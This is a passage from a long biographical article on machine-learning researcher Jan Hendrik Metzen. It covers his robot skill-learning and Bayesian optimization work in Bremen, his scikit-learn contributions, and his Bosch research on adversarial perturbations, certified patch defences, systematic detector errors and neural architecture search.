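# Jan Hendrik Metzen: career and research from Bremen robotics to Bosch and Aleph Alpha

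## Robot learning and the doctorate in Bremen, 2001 to 2016

Jan Hendrik Metzen is a German machine-learning researcher. He worked on robot learning in Bremen until early 2016, then on image recognition and automated network design at the engineering company Bosch until August 2024. Since September 2024 he has worked on language models at Aleph Alpha. His time in Bremen, about nine and a half years, is still the longest of the three.

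According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Metzen studied computer science at the University of Münster from October 2001 and received his diploma in August 2006. He held a scholarship from the German National Academic Foundation from 2004, according to his online résumé. In September 2006 he became a research assistant in the Robotics Research Group of the University of Bremen. From July 2007 to October 2009 he worked at the Bremen robotics centre of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) on robot learning and on brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn measured brain activity into commands for a machine. None of his later posts involved brain-computer interfaces. He returned to the university in November 2009 and stayed on its staff until February 2016.

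The university and DFKI overlapped, and so did Metzen's jobs there. While on the university's staff, he led a DFKI team of about ten researchers called "Sustained Learning", which worked on robot learning, from January 2013 to December 2015. From August 2014 to January 2016 he also led the Bremen part of CASCADE, a European Union project in surgical robotics. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CASCADE aimed to develop a control system for snake-like robotic catheters that work inside the heart and blood vessels under a surgeon's supervision. The Swiss university ZHAW lists a budget of about 4.3 million euros and a running time of February 2013 to January 2016, so Metzen took over the Bremen part halfway through. The most ambitious goal was a catheter that places an aortic valve implant on its own. *Cognitive AutonomouS CAtheters operating in Dynamic Environments*,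 the project's progress paper, describes the separate components as more promising and likely to help doctors much sooner.

### The thesis: finding skills in a continuous world

Metzen's own research in these years was mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The agent adjusts its behavior based on the numerical rewards it receives, without being shown the right actions. It can be a physical robot or, as in every experiment described below, a simulated one.

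The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Metzen and Kirchner (2013), in *Incremental learning of skill collections based on intrinsic motivation*, define it by four things: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P^a_{ss'}$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the expected reward $R^a_{ss'}$ for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A car's position alone would fail this condition, since where the car goes next also depends on its speed; position and speed together satisfy it. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and many methods look for a good one by estimating what each action is worth in each state:

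$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P^a_{ss'}\left[R^a_{ss'}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

So the value of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the states it may lead to. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent is not given $P$ or $R$ and has to estimate what it needs from experience.

Doing this from scratch for every new task is slow. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning the Structure of Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, published by Bremen on 21 February 2014, Metzen (2014) therefore has the agent build up a stock of skills, which are reusable pieces of behaviour that it learns once and applies to several tasks. The harder part is deciding, with no teacher or task as a guide, which skills are worth learning.

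Frank Kirchner, who worked at both the university and DFKI, supervised the thesis, and Hans-Jörg Kreowski reviewed it. Kirchner had already worked on related problems. In 1998 he published on teaching a six-legged walking machine by reinforcement learning, and in 2000 he and a colleague proposed a way to detect what the field calls bottlenecks.

A bottleneck is a narrow passage between two regions, like the doorway between two rooms. An agent that moves at random will stay in one room for a long time, so going through the door is a useful skill for any task on the other side. The agent first needs a map to find such doorways.

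In a world with finitely many states, the map is simple, with one node per state and one edge per observed move. But position and speed take infinitely many values, so each node has to stand for a whole neighbourhood of states, and the nodes' positions have to be chosen. Earlier methods placed them on a regular grid or spread them evenly over the states the agent had visited. In *Learning Graph-Based Representations for Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2013), Metzen objected that this ignores how the agent moves between states. His procedure, force-based iterative graph estimation (FIGE), scatters the nodes over the visited states and then repeatedly shifts each one under two pulls. One pull draws the node towards the average of the states nearest to it. The other draws it towards a position where the arrows between nodes match the observed moves in length and direction. The node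 moves by half the sum of the two pulls, scaled by a step size. Suppose a node sits at 2.0 on a line, the states around it average 2.4, and the observed moves would fit best from 2.2. The pulls are 0.4 and 0.2, so with a full step the node moves to 2.3. An edge then joins two nodes if the agent has moved from the neighbourhood of one to that of the other, and the edge's weight is the observed frequency of that move.

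FIGE needs all its data at once and the number of nodes fixed in advance. Metzen and Kirchner removed both restrictions with a version that starts from a single node and, as the agent explores, splits any node whose stored example states (typically 25) lie too far apart.

The algorithm then groups the nodes into clusters. Each node starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging neighbouring clusters if a random walk would cross easily between them. The rarely crossed borders that remain are the bottlenecks. Clustering too early makes gaps in a half-explored map look like walls, while clustering too late wastes experience the agent could have used for practice. Metzen's answer, which he had worked out for finite worlds in *Online Skill Discovery using Graph-based Clustering* (2013), was to cluster repeatedly while "assuming dense local connectivity in the face of uncertainty",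 which means treating gaps as open until the agent has explored them. Nodes separated in one round stay separated in later rounds, so that existing skills do not disappear.

Each pair of neighbouring clusters A and B then yields a skill, "get from A to B". The agent can start the skill anywhere in A. The skill ends when the agent leaves A, and succeeds if the agent comes out in B. In both experiments described below, the agent lost 1 point per step. It lost another 1,000 points in the first experiment, or 100 in the second, if it came out anywhere other than B. The skill is reusable because this reward doesn't depend on any outside task.

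That leaves the question of how the agent should divide its time between looking for new skills and practising the ones it has. Metzen and Kirchner gave it a "childhood", a period without any external reward, and an internal reward to steer by (the literature calls this intrinsic motivation). Plain exploration counts as one more option beside the skills, and a higher-level policy picks whichever promises the most internal reward. They tried two versions. Under the novelty version, a skill earns less the more often it has already led to similar states. Under the prediction-error version, the agent keeps a model $\hat P_o(s)$ of where skill $o$ leads from state $s$ and receives

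$$r=-1+\tanh\left(\sigma\lVert s'-\hat P_o(s)\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed scale. This is close to 0 when the model is badly wrong and close to −1 when it is right. Either way a well-practised skill earns less and less, and the agent goes back to exploring.

### Four valleys and an octopus arm

The main test was a simulated car in a landscape of four valleys, arranged two by two. The car's push added 0.001 to its speed per step in each direction, while gravity could take away up to 0.004, so the car had to gather momentum before it could climb a slope. After its childhood, the agent faced 12 tasks, one for each ordered pair of valleys. In each task, it had to drive from the floor of one valley to the floor of the other and slow down there. Metzen and Kirchner ran every setting ten times and compared the results with those of a learner that had neither skills nor a childhood.

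At first the skills reached their goal about 25% of the time. After about 100,000 steps of childhood, they reached it 70% of the time when the agent was rewarded for prediction error and 80% when it was rewarded for novelty. (100% is impossible because a car already speeding towards the wrong valley cannot always stop.) Metzen and Kirchner explain the gap convincingly. Exploration is erratic, so its outcome stays hard to predict, and an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps returning to it before the skills are finished. They recommended rewarding novelty, or the *change* in prediction error. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, an overview from 2014, cites a similar finding by Santucci and colleagues that rewarding improvement in a skill worked better than rewarding prediction errors.

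On the 12 tasks, the results depended on the length of the agent's childhood. With 10,000 steps, the agent at first learned faster than the plain learner but settled on considerably worse solutions, probably because it had not yet found all the skills it needed. With 30,000 steps, the novelty version came close to the best possible performance. With 50,000 or more, both versions reached that level much faster than the plain learner, even though their skills were still far from perfect. The plain learner eventually did slightly better, because an agent restricted to its skills cannot take some of the best routes.

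That speed-up leaves out the 50,000 steps of childhood, which the plain learner never had, because the learning curves start when childhood ends. This hardly matters if those steps are easy to run or if many tasks follow them, but it would matter for only one or two tasks.

The quality of the map also matters a good deal. In his separate study of FIGE, Metzen used the same four valleys and varied the number of nodes. With 50 nodes, every placement method did worse than learning without skills. With 150, only FIGE clearly beat learning without skills. With 500, the choice of method made little difference, except that the regular grid did poorly at every size.

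The other test in the 2013 paper with Kirchner, a simulated octopus arm, has no bottlenecks, so the clusters grouped arm postures that lie a few steps apart. The agent observes 98 numbers and sets three controls. Its skills used a very small, simple form of neural network, a model made of layers of units whose connection strengths (weights) are learned from data. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a squashing function. This network had a single layer of three such units, each with 98 inputs and a constant, for 297 weights in all. An evolutionary search tuned the weights by trying variations and keeping the best. The networks Metzen later studied at Bosch have many layers. Even with this small network, the arm in one run reached its target in 22 steps by chaining three skills, which contracted the arm, unrolled its first half and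 then unrolled its second half. Agents with skills generally learned faster in this test too, though the learner without skills caught up given enough time.

All of this work was done in simulation on benchmark problems, with childhood and adult tasks set in the same world. The idea of representing a continuous world as a discrete graph has lasted. In *Skill Discovery for Exploration and Planning using Deep Skill Graphs*, Bagaria, Senthil and Konidaris also have an agent build such a graph during a training phase without tasks, then use it to plan towards new goals. Metzen and Kirchner did not build a hierarchy in which skills call other skills, but they suggested that the tree of merged clusters might be a starting point. Ten years later, *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still listed this as the gap in graph-based methods, since all existing ones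 produced a single level of skills.

### Choosing the next trial

A real robot arm can make perhaps a few hundred attempts, far fewer than the 100,000 possible for a simulated car, so it needs a different kind of learning. Towards the end of his Bremen years, Metzen turned to Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best setting of something that can only be tested a limited number of times, using a statistical model to choose each next trial. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at an untried point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

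What remains is a rule for turning predictions into a choice. A common one scores each candidate by its predicted value $\mu$ plus a multiple of its uncertainty $\sigma$ (here the standard deviation of the prediction):

$$\text{score}=\mu+\kappa\sigma$$

With $\kappa=1$, a candidate setting A with a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 5.5. Setting B, with a predicted value of 4 and an uncertainty of 2, scores 6, so the next trial goes to B. B has the lower predicted value, but it might turn out much better, and testing it gives more information. With $\kappa=0$ the rule is greedy and picks A. B scores higher once $\kappa$ exceeds $2/3$. In his robot experiments Metzen set $\kappa$ to 5, which strongly favours uncertain settings.

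Metzen (2015), in *Active Contextual Entropy Search*, dealt with a robot that has to master a whole range of tasks, say throwing a ball at any spot in an area, and may pick its own practice targets. Picking them by reward is treacherous. A distant target demands faster joints, and fast joints cost points, so a low score may mean bad settings or simply a hard target. Metzen's method looks at information instead. For every target there is a probability distribution over which settings are best, and its entropy $H$ measures how spread out, and so how uncertain, that distribution is. As *Factored Contextual Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization* (2019), a later work that takes the method up, explains it, the gain for a target $c$ from an imagined throw, at that target or any other, is

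$$\text{gain}_c=H_c-\mathbb E\,[H_c^{+}]$$

where $H_c$ is the entropy for target $c$ on the data so far, $H_c^{+}$ is the entropy once the result of the throw has joined the data, and $\mathbb E$ averages over the possible results, weighted by the model's prediction. The robot adds this up over many targets and makes the throw with the largest total. A throw at one spot thus gets credit for what it reveals about the others.

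Metzen tested this on a simulation of COMPI, a robot arm, throwing at an area 1.5 by 2 metres. Only two settings varied: the duration of the movement and the final angle of the first joint. Over 20 runs, with 16 test targets, random practice was slowest. The value-plus-uncertainty rule did better but used many throws on extreme settings, where uncertainty is always high. Choosing the settings by information gain was better still. Letting the robot choose its targets as well was best, provided that the sum ran over 20 neighbouring targets rather than one. With 20, the robot avoided targets at the edge of the area, which reveal little about the rest. The comparison included only one other way of picking targets, which was random choice. Metzen left comparison with other active methods, including one he and Alexander Fabisch had published in 2014, for later.

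Within a few months he had found a flaw in the information-based approach itself. Suppose settings 1.50 and 1.55 both look like the optimum and behave almost identically. Entropy search will spend trials on telling them apart, although nothing hangs on the answer. Meanwhile a setting at 4.0, unlikely but unexplored, could be far better than either. Metzen (2016), in *Minimum Regret Search for Single- and Multi-Task Optimization*, proposed to measure what one actually cares about, the simple regret

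$$R_f(\tilde x)=\max_x f(x)-f(\tilde x)$$

which is the gap between the best possible result and the result of the setting $\tilde x$ that the search finally recommends. Minimum regret search picks the trial that promises the largest fall in expected regret. In the example it goes to 4.0.

He compared the rules on 250 artificial functions of two variables. After 100 trials, entropy search and minimum regret search had nearly identical median regret, but the mean was about ten times higher for entropy search because a few of its runs went badly. Ten of its 250 runs ended with a regret above 0.01, against 4 for minimum regret search. Expected improvement, an older rule that needs less computation, also had only 4 such runs, but its median regret was about ten times higher than that of the other two. A difference of six runs is weak evidence, though the mechanism behind it is clear, and minimum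 regret search also had a better mean when Metzen deliberately gave the optimizer a slightly wrong model of the functions.

The two methods performed equally well when the ball-throwing arm had one or two movable joints, and minimum regret search was slightly better when it had three or four. Metzen guessed that more dimensions leave more neglected regions where regret could be large, but said that this needed checking. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016 and listed his affiliations as the University of Bremen and Bosch, which he had joined in March.

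### Code for scikit-learn

Gaussian processes also led to what is probably Metzen's most widely used work from Bremen, his contributions to scikit-learn, a free, open-source machine-learning library for Python. An older CV by Metzen dates his role as a volunteer core contributor from January 2016. On *Jan Hendrik Metzen's website*, he lists tools for probability calibration (correcting a classifier so that events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time), kernel ridge regression (a curve-fitting method), and "a complete redesign of the Gaussian process module".

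The redesign came out on 28 September 2016 in scikit-learn's *Version 0.18* (2016), and he is the only person credited for it in the release notes. It provided separate tools for predicting numbers and categories. Users could now assemble their own kernels, the functions that set how strongly a measurement at one point affects the prediction at another. The software could tune a kernel's parameters using gradients and draw sample functions from the model, before or after it was fitted to data. Minimum regret search depends on this sampling because it estimates expected regret from 1,000 sampled functions at a time.

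Redesigning the method does not remove all its limits. According to the library's guide to *Gaussian Processes*, they lose efficiency beyond a few dozen input features, so they suit a robot arm with five settings but are a poor match for photographs.

By October 2025 Metzen was describing himself as a "recently mostly inactive" contributor, but scikit-learn still documented the same two tools in January 2026. scikit-optimize, a separate library for Bayesian optimization, also builds its Gaussian process class on his, as its *Source code for skopt.learning.gaussian_process.gpr* shows.

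## Robust image recognition at Bosch, 2016 to 2024

At Bosch, Metzen's research moved from robot arms to photographs. His CV lists two posts there, research scientist from March 2016 to December 2019 and then Senior Expert for "Robust Scalable Perception" until August 2024. Both entries name the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, which Bosch founded ten months after he started, on 1 January 2017, according to the company's factsheet *Research on artificial intelligence*. The center grew "out of existing competence centers", according to The Org's company directory page *Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI)*. Metzen probably started in one of those, and his CV uses the later name for the whole period.

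The Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence opened with about 100 experts in Germany, India and the United States, and Bosch planned to invest 300 million euros in it by 2021. According to the centre's *Deep Learning* page, one of its main fields was perception for driver assistance and automated driving. Metzen describes his aim there as making AI, and computer vision in particular, "robust, reliable, and safe". In his papers, the danger is usually that a car or robot misreads a scene because someone has tampered with the image or because the scene is unusual. He has made no known public statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. He also studied neural architecture search, which uses algorithms to choose a network's layout.

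### Detecting manipulated images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In a photograph it can be too faint for a person to notice, while random noise of the same strength usually does little harm. An explanation that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2015 starts from the weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ in a single unit of the network, with inputs $x$ and weights $w$. Noise $\eta$ changes that sum to

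$$w^{\top}(x+\eta)=w^{\top}x+w^{\top}\eta$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and the noise changes every number by 1. If the changes are randomly positive or negative, most of them cancel and the sum typically moves by 5 or 6. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up and the sum moves by 307.

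Tanay and Griffin objected to this explanation in 2016 because the ordinary part of the sum, $w^{\top}x$, also grows with the number of pixels. They attributed the problem to a network's border between two classes. If the border runs close to the natural images and nearly parallel to them, a small change in the right direction moves an image across it.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and three Bosch colleagues, including Genewein and Volker Fischer, attached a small second network, the detector, to an inner layer of an image classifier. Most defences at the time tried instead to make the classifier itself harder to fool. They first trained the classifier as usual and froze its weights. Then they made a manipulated copy of every training image and trained the detector to tell originals from copies. The detector outputs the probability that an image has been tampered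 with, so a car could hand control back to the driver when that probability is high. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, because the classifier has already extracted fairly abstract features there but still keeps the full spatial detail.

The main test used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, on which the classifier was right 91.3% of the time. Half of the detector's test images were manipulated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy, and more than 90% of the time against those that pushed it below 10%. On larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, another standard collection, it was right at least 85% of the time, except against one attack at its weakest setting, where it did no better than chance.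 A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack caught the weak version 78% of the time, which suggests that the weak version left detectable traces and that the first detector's training had failed.

Testing on an even mix of manipulated and unmanipulated images makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice. On a road, perhaps one image in a thousand would be manipulated, or even fewer. At one in a thousand, a detector that misclassifies 10% of each kind of image would raise about 100 false alarms for every manipulated image.

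Metzen and colleagues also built an attack that tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. At some settings, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to near chance. Retraining the detector against such attacks raised its accuracy to over 70%. Later work, including *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), found such detectors unreliable against attackers who know about them.

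### One pattern for every image

An attacker who tailors noise to each image has to know the image in advance, which is hard when the images come from a moving car. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the same fixed change causes errors on many inputs. Other researchers had already found such perturbations for networks that assign one label to a whole image. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) asked whether such perturbations also exist for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel as road, building, person and so on. Besides Fischer, Metzen's co-authors were Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg and Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi, then also at Freiburg, who is cited here as Kumar but uses the surname Mummadi on later papers with Metzen.

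The answer was not obvious, because the label of each pixel depends on a wide area of the image. These areas overlap, so noise chosen for one pixel also affects the labels of its neighbours.

Experiments on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities, showed that such patterns exist. The patterns changed no colour value by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, which people notice only on close inspection. One fixed pattern made the network output the labels of an unrelated street scene, whatever the camera had recorded. On images not used to make the pattern, 91% of the pixels got the label of the unrelated scene. Another pattern hid pedestrians by changing the labels of 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as people, while leaving 86% of the other labels unchanged.

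The patterns also worked on a similar set of street images, though moderately less well. On a different network, the first pattern still cut the output's overlap with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the output's overlap with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%, so the attack could disrupt this network without making it produce that scene. Metzen and colleagues cautioned that their method needs precise control over the digital image, and that in 2017 nobody had yet shown a practical attack of this sort on an automated driving system.

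The follow-up was a defence. Adversarial training, the usual approach, means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers on the attacked images. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, noticed that this prepares the network for a stronger opponent than necessary. Write $L$ for the network's error on an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\xi$ for a perturbation within the allowed strength. Then the two risks are

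$$\rho_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb E\,[L(x+\xi,y)]\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\big[\max_{\xi}L(x+\xi,y)\big]=\rho_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over all images. On the left the attacker must pick one $\xi$ for all of them, and on the right a new one for each. Say there are two images and two patterns, and each pattern fools the network on a different image. A tailoring attacker succeeds on both images, a universal one on only one of the two.

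Training against $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ therefore also protects against universal perturbations, but it reduces accuracy on clean images more than it should. Training directly against $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ would take far too long, since finding a good universal pattern requires many images at every step. Shared adversarial training is a compromise that splits each training batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. Larger groups bring the risk closer to $\rho_{\text{uni}}$, and the method needs about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

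Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the strength, on the 0 to 255 scale, of the weakest universal perturbation that makes the network wrong on 75% of images. On CIFAR10, the undefended network had an accuracy of 93.25% and a robustness of 14.9. Training with groups of 64 images raised robustness to 22.7 without loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy reduced to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training came surprisingly close, with robustness only about 5 points lower at equal accuracy. On 200 classes of ImageNet, robustness rose from 8.4 to 15.0 without loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 when accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. Perturbations of that strength are plainly visible to a person.

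The gap between the two kinds of training was wider on Cityscapes. On clean images, both defended networks scored around 45% overlap with the correct labels, compared with 49.3% without a defence. The numbers below show how strong the attack's noise had to be.

| Attack on Cityscapes | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, forcing a chosen scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
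| One pattern, causing any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Tailored noise, forcing a chosen scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The last row shows the drawback of shared training, which is weaker protection against noise tailored to a single picture. Tailored noise can weaken the picture's existing edges, while a universal pattern is made without knowledge of the picture and can only add structure. Shared training mostly teaches the network to resist added structure, so ordinary adversarial training is the better choice for a defender who expects tailored attacks.

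All of these robustness figures are upper bounds, because they record the weakest perturbation that the researchers' own attack found, and a better attack might find a weaker one.

### Patches and proofs

Many defences have failed because of that weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recounts how attacks designed for particular defences got past more than 50 of them from leading machine-learning venues. A certified defence is meant to end this contest between attackers and defenders. It comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind, even one not yet invented, can change a given prediction. Metzen had already co-authored a paper on provable defences in 2018 with Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter. Kolter worked with Bosch while still teaching at Carnegie Mellon University.

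From 2021 the attack in question was the adversarial patch, a change confined to a small region of an image but unlimited in strength there. It is the most practical of the attacks described so far, since anyone can print a patch and stick it on a wall. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, add that a working patch is easy to pass on and would threaten every car with the same perception system. (Maksym Yatsura was a colleague at Bosch.)

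Their method, BagCert, lets regions of the image vote. The network scores many small, overlapping regions separately, and the class with the most votes wins. Each region's score depends only on the few pixels in and around it, so a small patch can reach only a limited number of votes, however strong it is. Suppose 60 regions vote for "car" and 25 for "truck", and a patch of the stated size can touch at most 15 regions. In the worst case it switches 15 votes from "car" to "truck". The result is then 45 against 40, and the prediction stands. In general the lead has to exceed twice the number of votes within the patch's reach:

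$$60-25=35>2\cdot 15=30$$

If the patch could reach 20 regions, the worst case would be 40 against 45, so the prediction could not be certified, though it might still survive a real attack.

This simple rule assumes that every vote the patch can reach was for the right class. Often some were not, so the attacker has less to gain. Metzen and Yatsura give an example with a lead of 5 and a patch that reaches 3 regions. The simple rule requires a lead above 6, so it does not certify the image. But those 3 regions contribute only 1 to the lead, and the other regions contribute 4. The patch can reduce that 4 by at most 3, so the right class still wins by 1. Checking each possible patch position in this way raised the share of certified images by about 3 percentage points.

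On CIFAR10, BagCert classified 86% of clean images correctly and could certify a correct answer on 60% against any patch of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of the image. Checking all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 788 seconds for a comparable earlier method. Attackers can also use patches that aren't square. A faster variant of the earlier method lost nearly all its certificates when the patch was a thin horizontal strip, while BagCert kept at least 40% for any rectangle with the same number of pixels. On ImageNet, BagCert certified only 22.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, which was more than the methods Metzen and Yatsura compared it with but far less than a car would need.

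BagCert also requires a network designed to look at small regions of the image. Many newer vision networks are transformers, which relate every part of the image to every other part, so a patch in one corner can affect the labels in another. Metzen and Mummadi helped write a 2022 paper on this weakness. Certifying segmentation by transformers required a different approach, which Metzen and Yatsura developed with Matthias Hein, a machine-learning professor at the University of Tübingen. Bosch had endowed Hein's chair with 5.5 million euros, according to Cyber Valley's *Top researcher appointed Bosch-endowed chair*.

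Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, cut the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch they want to withstand. They make, say, five versions of the image, each showing every fifth strip and hiding the rest. An image-repair network fills in the hidden parts, and an ordinary segmentation network labels each repaired version. Each pixel gets the label that most of the five results give it. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring strips, so it can spoil at most two versions. If all five agree on a pixel in the clean image, at least three will still give it the same label after such an attack, enough for a majority.

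With this scheme the researchers could certify correct labels for 46% of pixels on ADE20K, a varied set of everyday scenes, against patches covering 0.5% of the image. But rebuilding a scene from a fifth of its strips reduced the overlap with the correct labels, averaged over classes, from 53.1% for the unprotected network to 24.9%. A weaker guarantee avoids that loss by leaving the ordinary output unchanged, and ensures only that a successful attack will trigger an alert. It covered 63% of pixels against patches of 1%, but also raised false alerts on about 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

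Speed is another obstacle. Certifying 2,000 images with the stronger guarantee took 1.2 hours on five graphics processors, or about 11 seconds of processor time per image. The method's main advantage is that it works with any existing segmentation network without retraining.

The wider problem remains unsolved. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that work on attacks against language models is making no progress, describes progress as slow even on small perturbations, the kind Metzen started with. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that methods for judging attacks have not improved as fast as the attacks, so a defence may look strong only because the test was weak. That doubt applies to the detector and to shared adversarial training, but not to the certificates, which do not rely on test attacks. The certificates hold only for patches up to a size assumed in advance.

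### Searching for systematic errors

An image recognition system can also fail without any attacker. In his later work at Bosch, Metzen looked for systematic errors, which are narrow groups of images on which a network performs badly despite good average performance. Real photographs rarely cover every combination of vehicle, colour, angle and background, so the tester has to make the images. Computer graphics give exact control but require hand-built 3D models. Image generators avoid that work because they need only a text prompt, but their output tends not to match instructions such as "rotated by 50 degrees".

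Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) chained several generators, each handling one property, in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. SCROD stands for "Segment Control Rotate Outpaint Detect". The first program cuts a car out of a photograph. A second repaints it in a chosen colour while keeping its outlines, and a third turns it to a chosen angle. The pipeline then sets the car's size and position and optionally paints a background around it, such as a street or beach. The object detector under test (a network that finds and names objects in an image) then has to recognise the car. Generating each image takes about 50 seconds.

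A detector called FCOS labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images of one test. When the researchers turned the car by another 10 degrees, FCOS identified it correctly in all 16. It also mistook a purple SUV on a beach for a bus in all 16 images, but identified it correctly in 13 when the car was larger.

The generated cars might just be bad pictures, but Boreiko and colleagues respond that most of the errors were specific to one detector. For instance, a detector called RetinaNet misidentified a yellow sports car on a grey background every time, usually as a "motorcycle", while another called Faster R-CNN made no mistakes on the same images. This is good evidence that those particular images were not the problem. The low average error rates they also cite are less convincing. The rate was 7% for the best of the five detectors but 59% for the worst, and some of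 the worst detector's errors may well come from the artificial images. The suitcase test is also limited because its 16 images show the same generated car with different backgrounds, so they don't show whether another purple coupé would have been recognised more often.

SCROD could place only one car in a scene and had to try combinations one by one. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) extended this kind of testing to scenes with two cars. YOLOv5x6, the detector with the 7% error rate in the SCROD tests, did worse on the error-prone two-car scenes than two detectors that it outperforms on standard measures.

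## Neural architecture search and other automation work at Bosch

Metzen's other subject at Bosch was automating the design of neural networks. His CV lists neural architecture search (NAS) under both of his posts there, and he was a core developer of Bosch's software for it. A network that runs well in a data centre may be far too slow for the small computer in a camera, so different hardware needs different networks. Metzen writes on his website that tailoring a network by hand to every type of hardware is "cumbersome and not scalable".

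Testing every possible design would be even worse. A network with ten layers and four options for each layer already allows

$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$$

designs. At one hour of training each, a single machine would need about 120 years to get through them, and real networks have more layers and more options.

Metzen's main collaborators in this work were Thomas Elsken, who worked at both Bosch and the University of Freiburg, and Frank Hutter of Freiburg, who later held a second post at Bosch. Hutter went on to co-found Prior Labs, which builds AI models for spreadsheets and databases. The software company SAP is acquiring it, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PriorLabs acquired by SAP* (2026).

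### The 2019 survey

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of 21 pages, sorted the methods of the field by three choices. The search space is the set of designs the algorithm may pick, the search strategy decides which design to try next, and performance estimation is the way of judging a design. In symbols, the task is

$$\min_{A\in\mathcal A}L_{\text{val}}(A,w_A^*)\quad\text{where}\quad w_A^*=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(A,w)$$

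Here $A$ is a design from the search space $\mathcal A$, and $w$ denotes its weights. The right-hand part describes training one design until its error on the training images, $L_{\text{train}}$, is as low as possible. The left-hand part describes comparing the trained designs by their error on other images, $L_{\text{val}}$. Each comparison therefore requires a full training run, so the search takes a lot of computation.

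A common way to shrink the search space is to look for one small block of layers, called a cell, and stack copies of it. Twenty layers with four options each allow about 1.1 trillion designs. If the network consists of four copies of a five-layer cell, only $4^5=1{,}024$ remain. But a person has to fix how the cells are arranged, so the search cannot find a better arrangement.

Search strategies include random choice, evolution, reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization, which Metzen knew from his work with robots. A newer strategy delays the choice between options until the end. For example, a layer could be either a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, or a pooling step, which condenses neighbouring values into one. The network computes both and starts with an equal mix of the two, which training adjusts together with the weights. If the convolution's share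 rises to 80%, the final design keeps only the convolution.

The simplest shortcut for performance estimation is to train each candidate only briefly. This works if short runs rank the designs in the same order as full training would, but Elsken and colleagues warned that the order can change a great deal. Another shortcut is to build one large network that contains all the options. In the example with ten layers, it would hold 40 layers, and each of the million designs would be one path through it. The researchers train this network once and can then test any path without further training. However, the large network's weights are a compromise between all the paths, so a design may do better or worse with weights of its own.

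Elsken and colleagues thought much remained unsolved. Most researchers were searching for image classifiers, where little was left to gain because people had already found very good designs by hand. Results were hard to compare, because a group that reported a lower error might simply have used better training tricks, so Elsken and colleagues called for common benchmarks. They also complained that the searches gave little insight into why the resulting designs worked.

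*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of 1,000 papers, still used the three-part division, although Elsken and Hutter also helped write that review.

### Networks that inherit their training

Early searches took thousands of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), and most optimized only for accuracy, regardless of the network's size. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) addressed both problems with LEMONADE, an algorithm they presented in *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution*. Like other evolutionary methods, it keeps a population of networks, makes altered copies called children, and discards the networks that perform worst. In most such methods, a child starts with random weights and must be trained from scratch. In LEMONADE, it starts with its parent's trained weights, which is why the title refers to Jean-Baptiste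 Lamarck, the naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

The difficulty is that the child has a different layout, so the parent's weights don't simply fit. For changes that enlarge the network, there is an exact solution. Write $N^w$ for the parent and $TN^{\tilde w}$ for the enlarged child. The algorithm sets the child's weights $\tilde w$ so that

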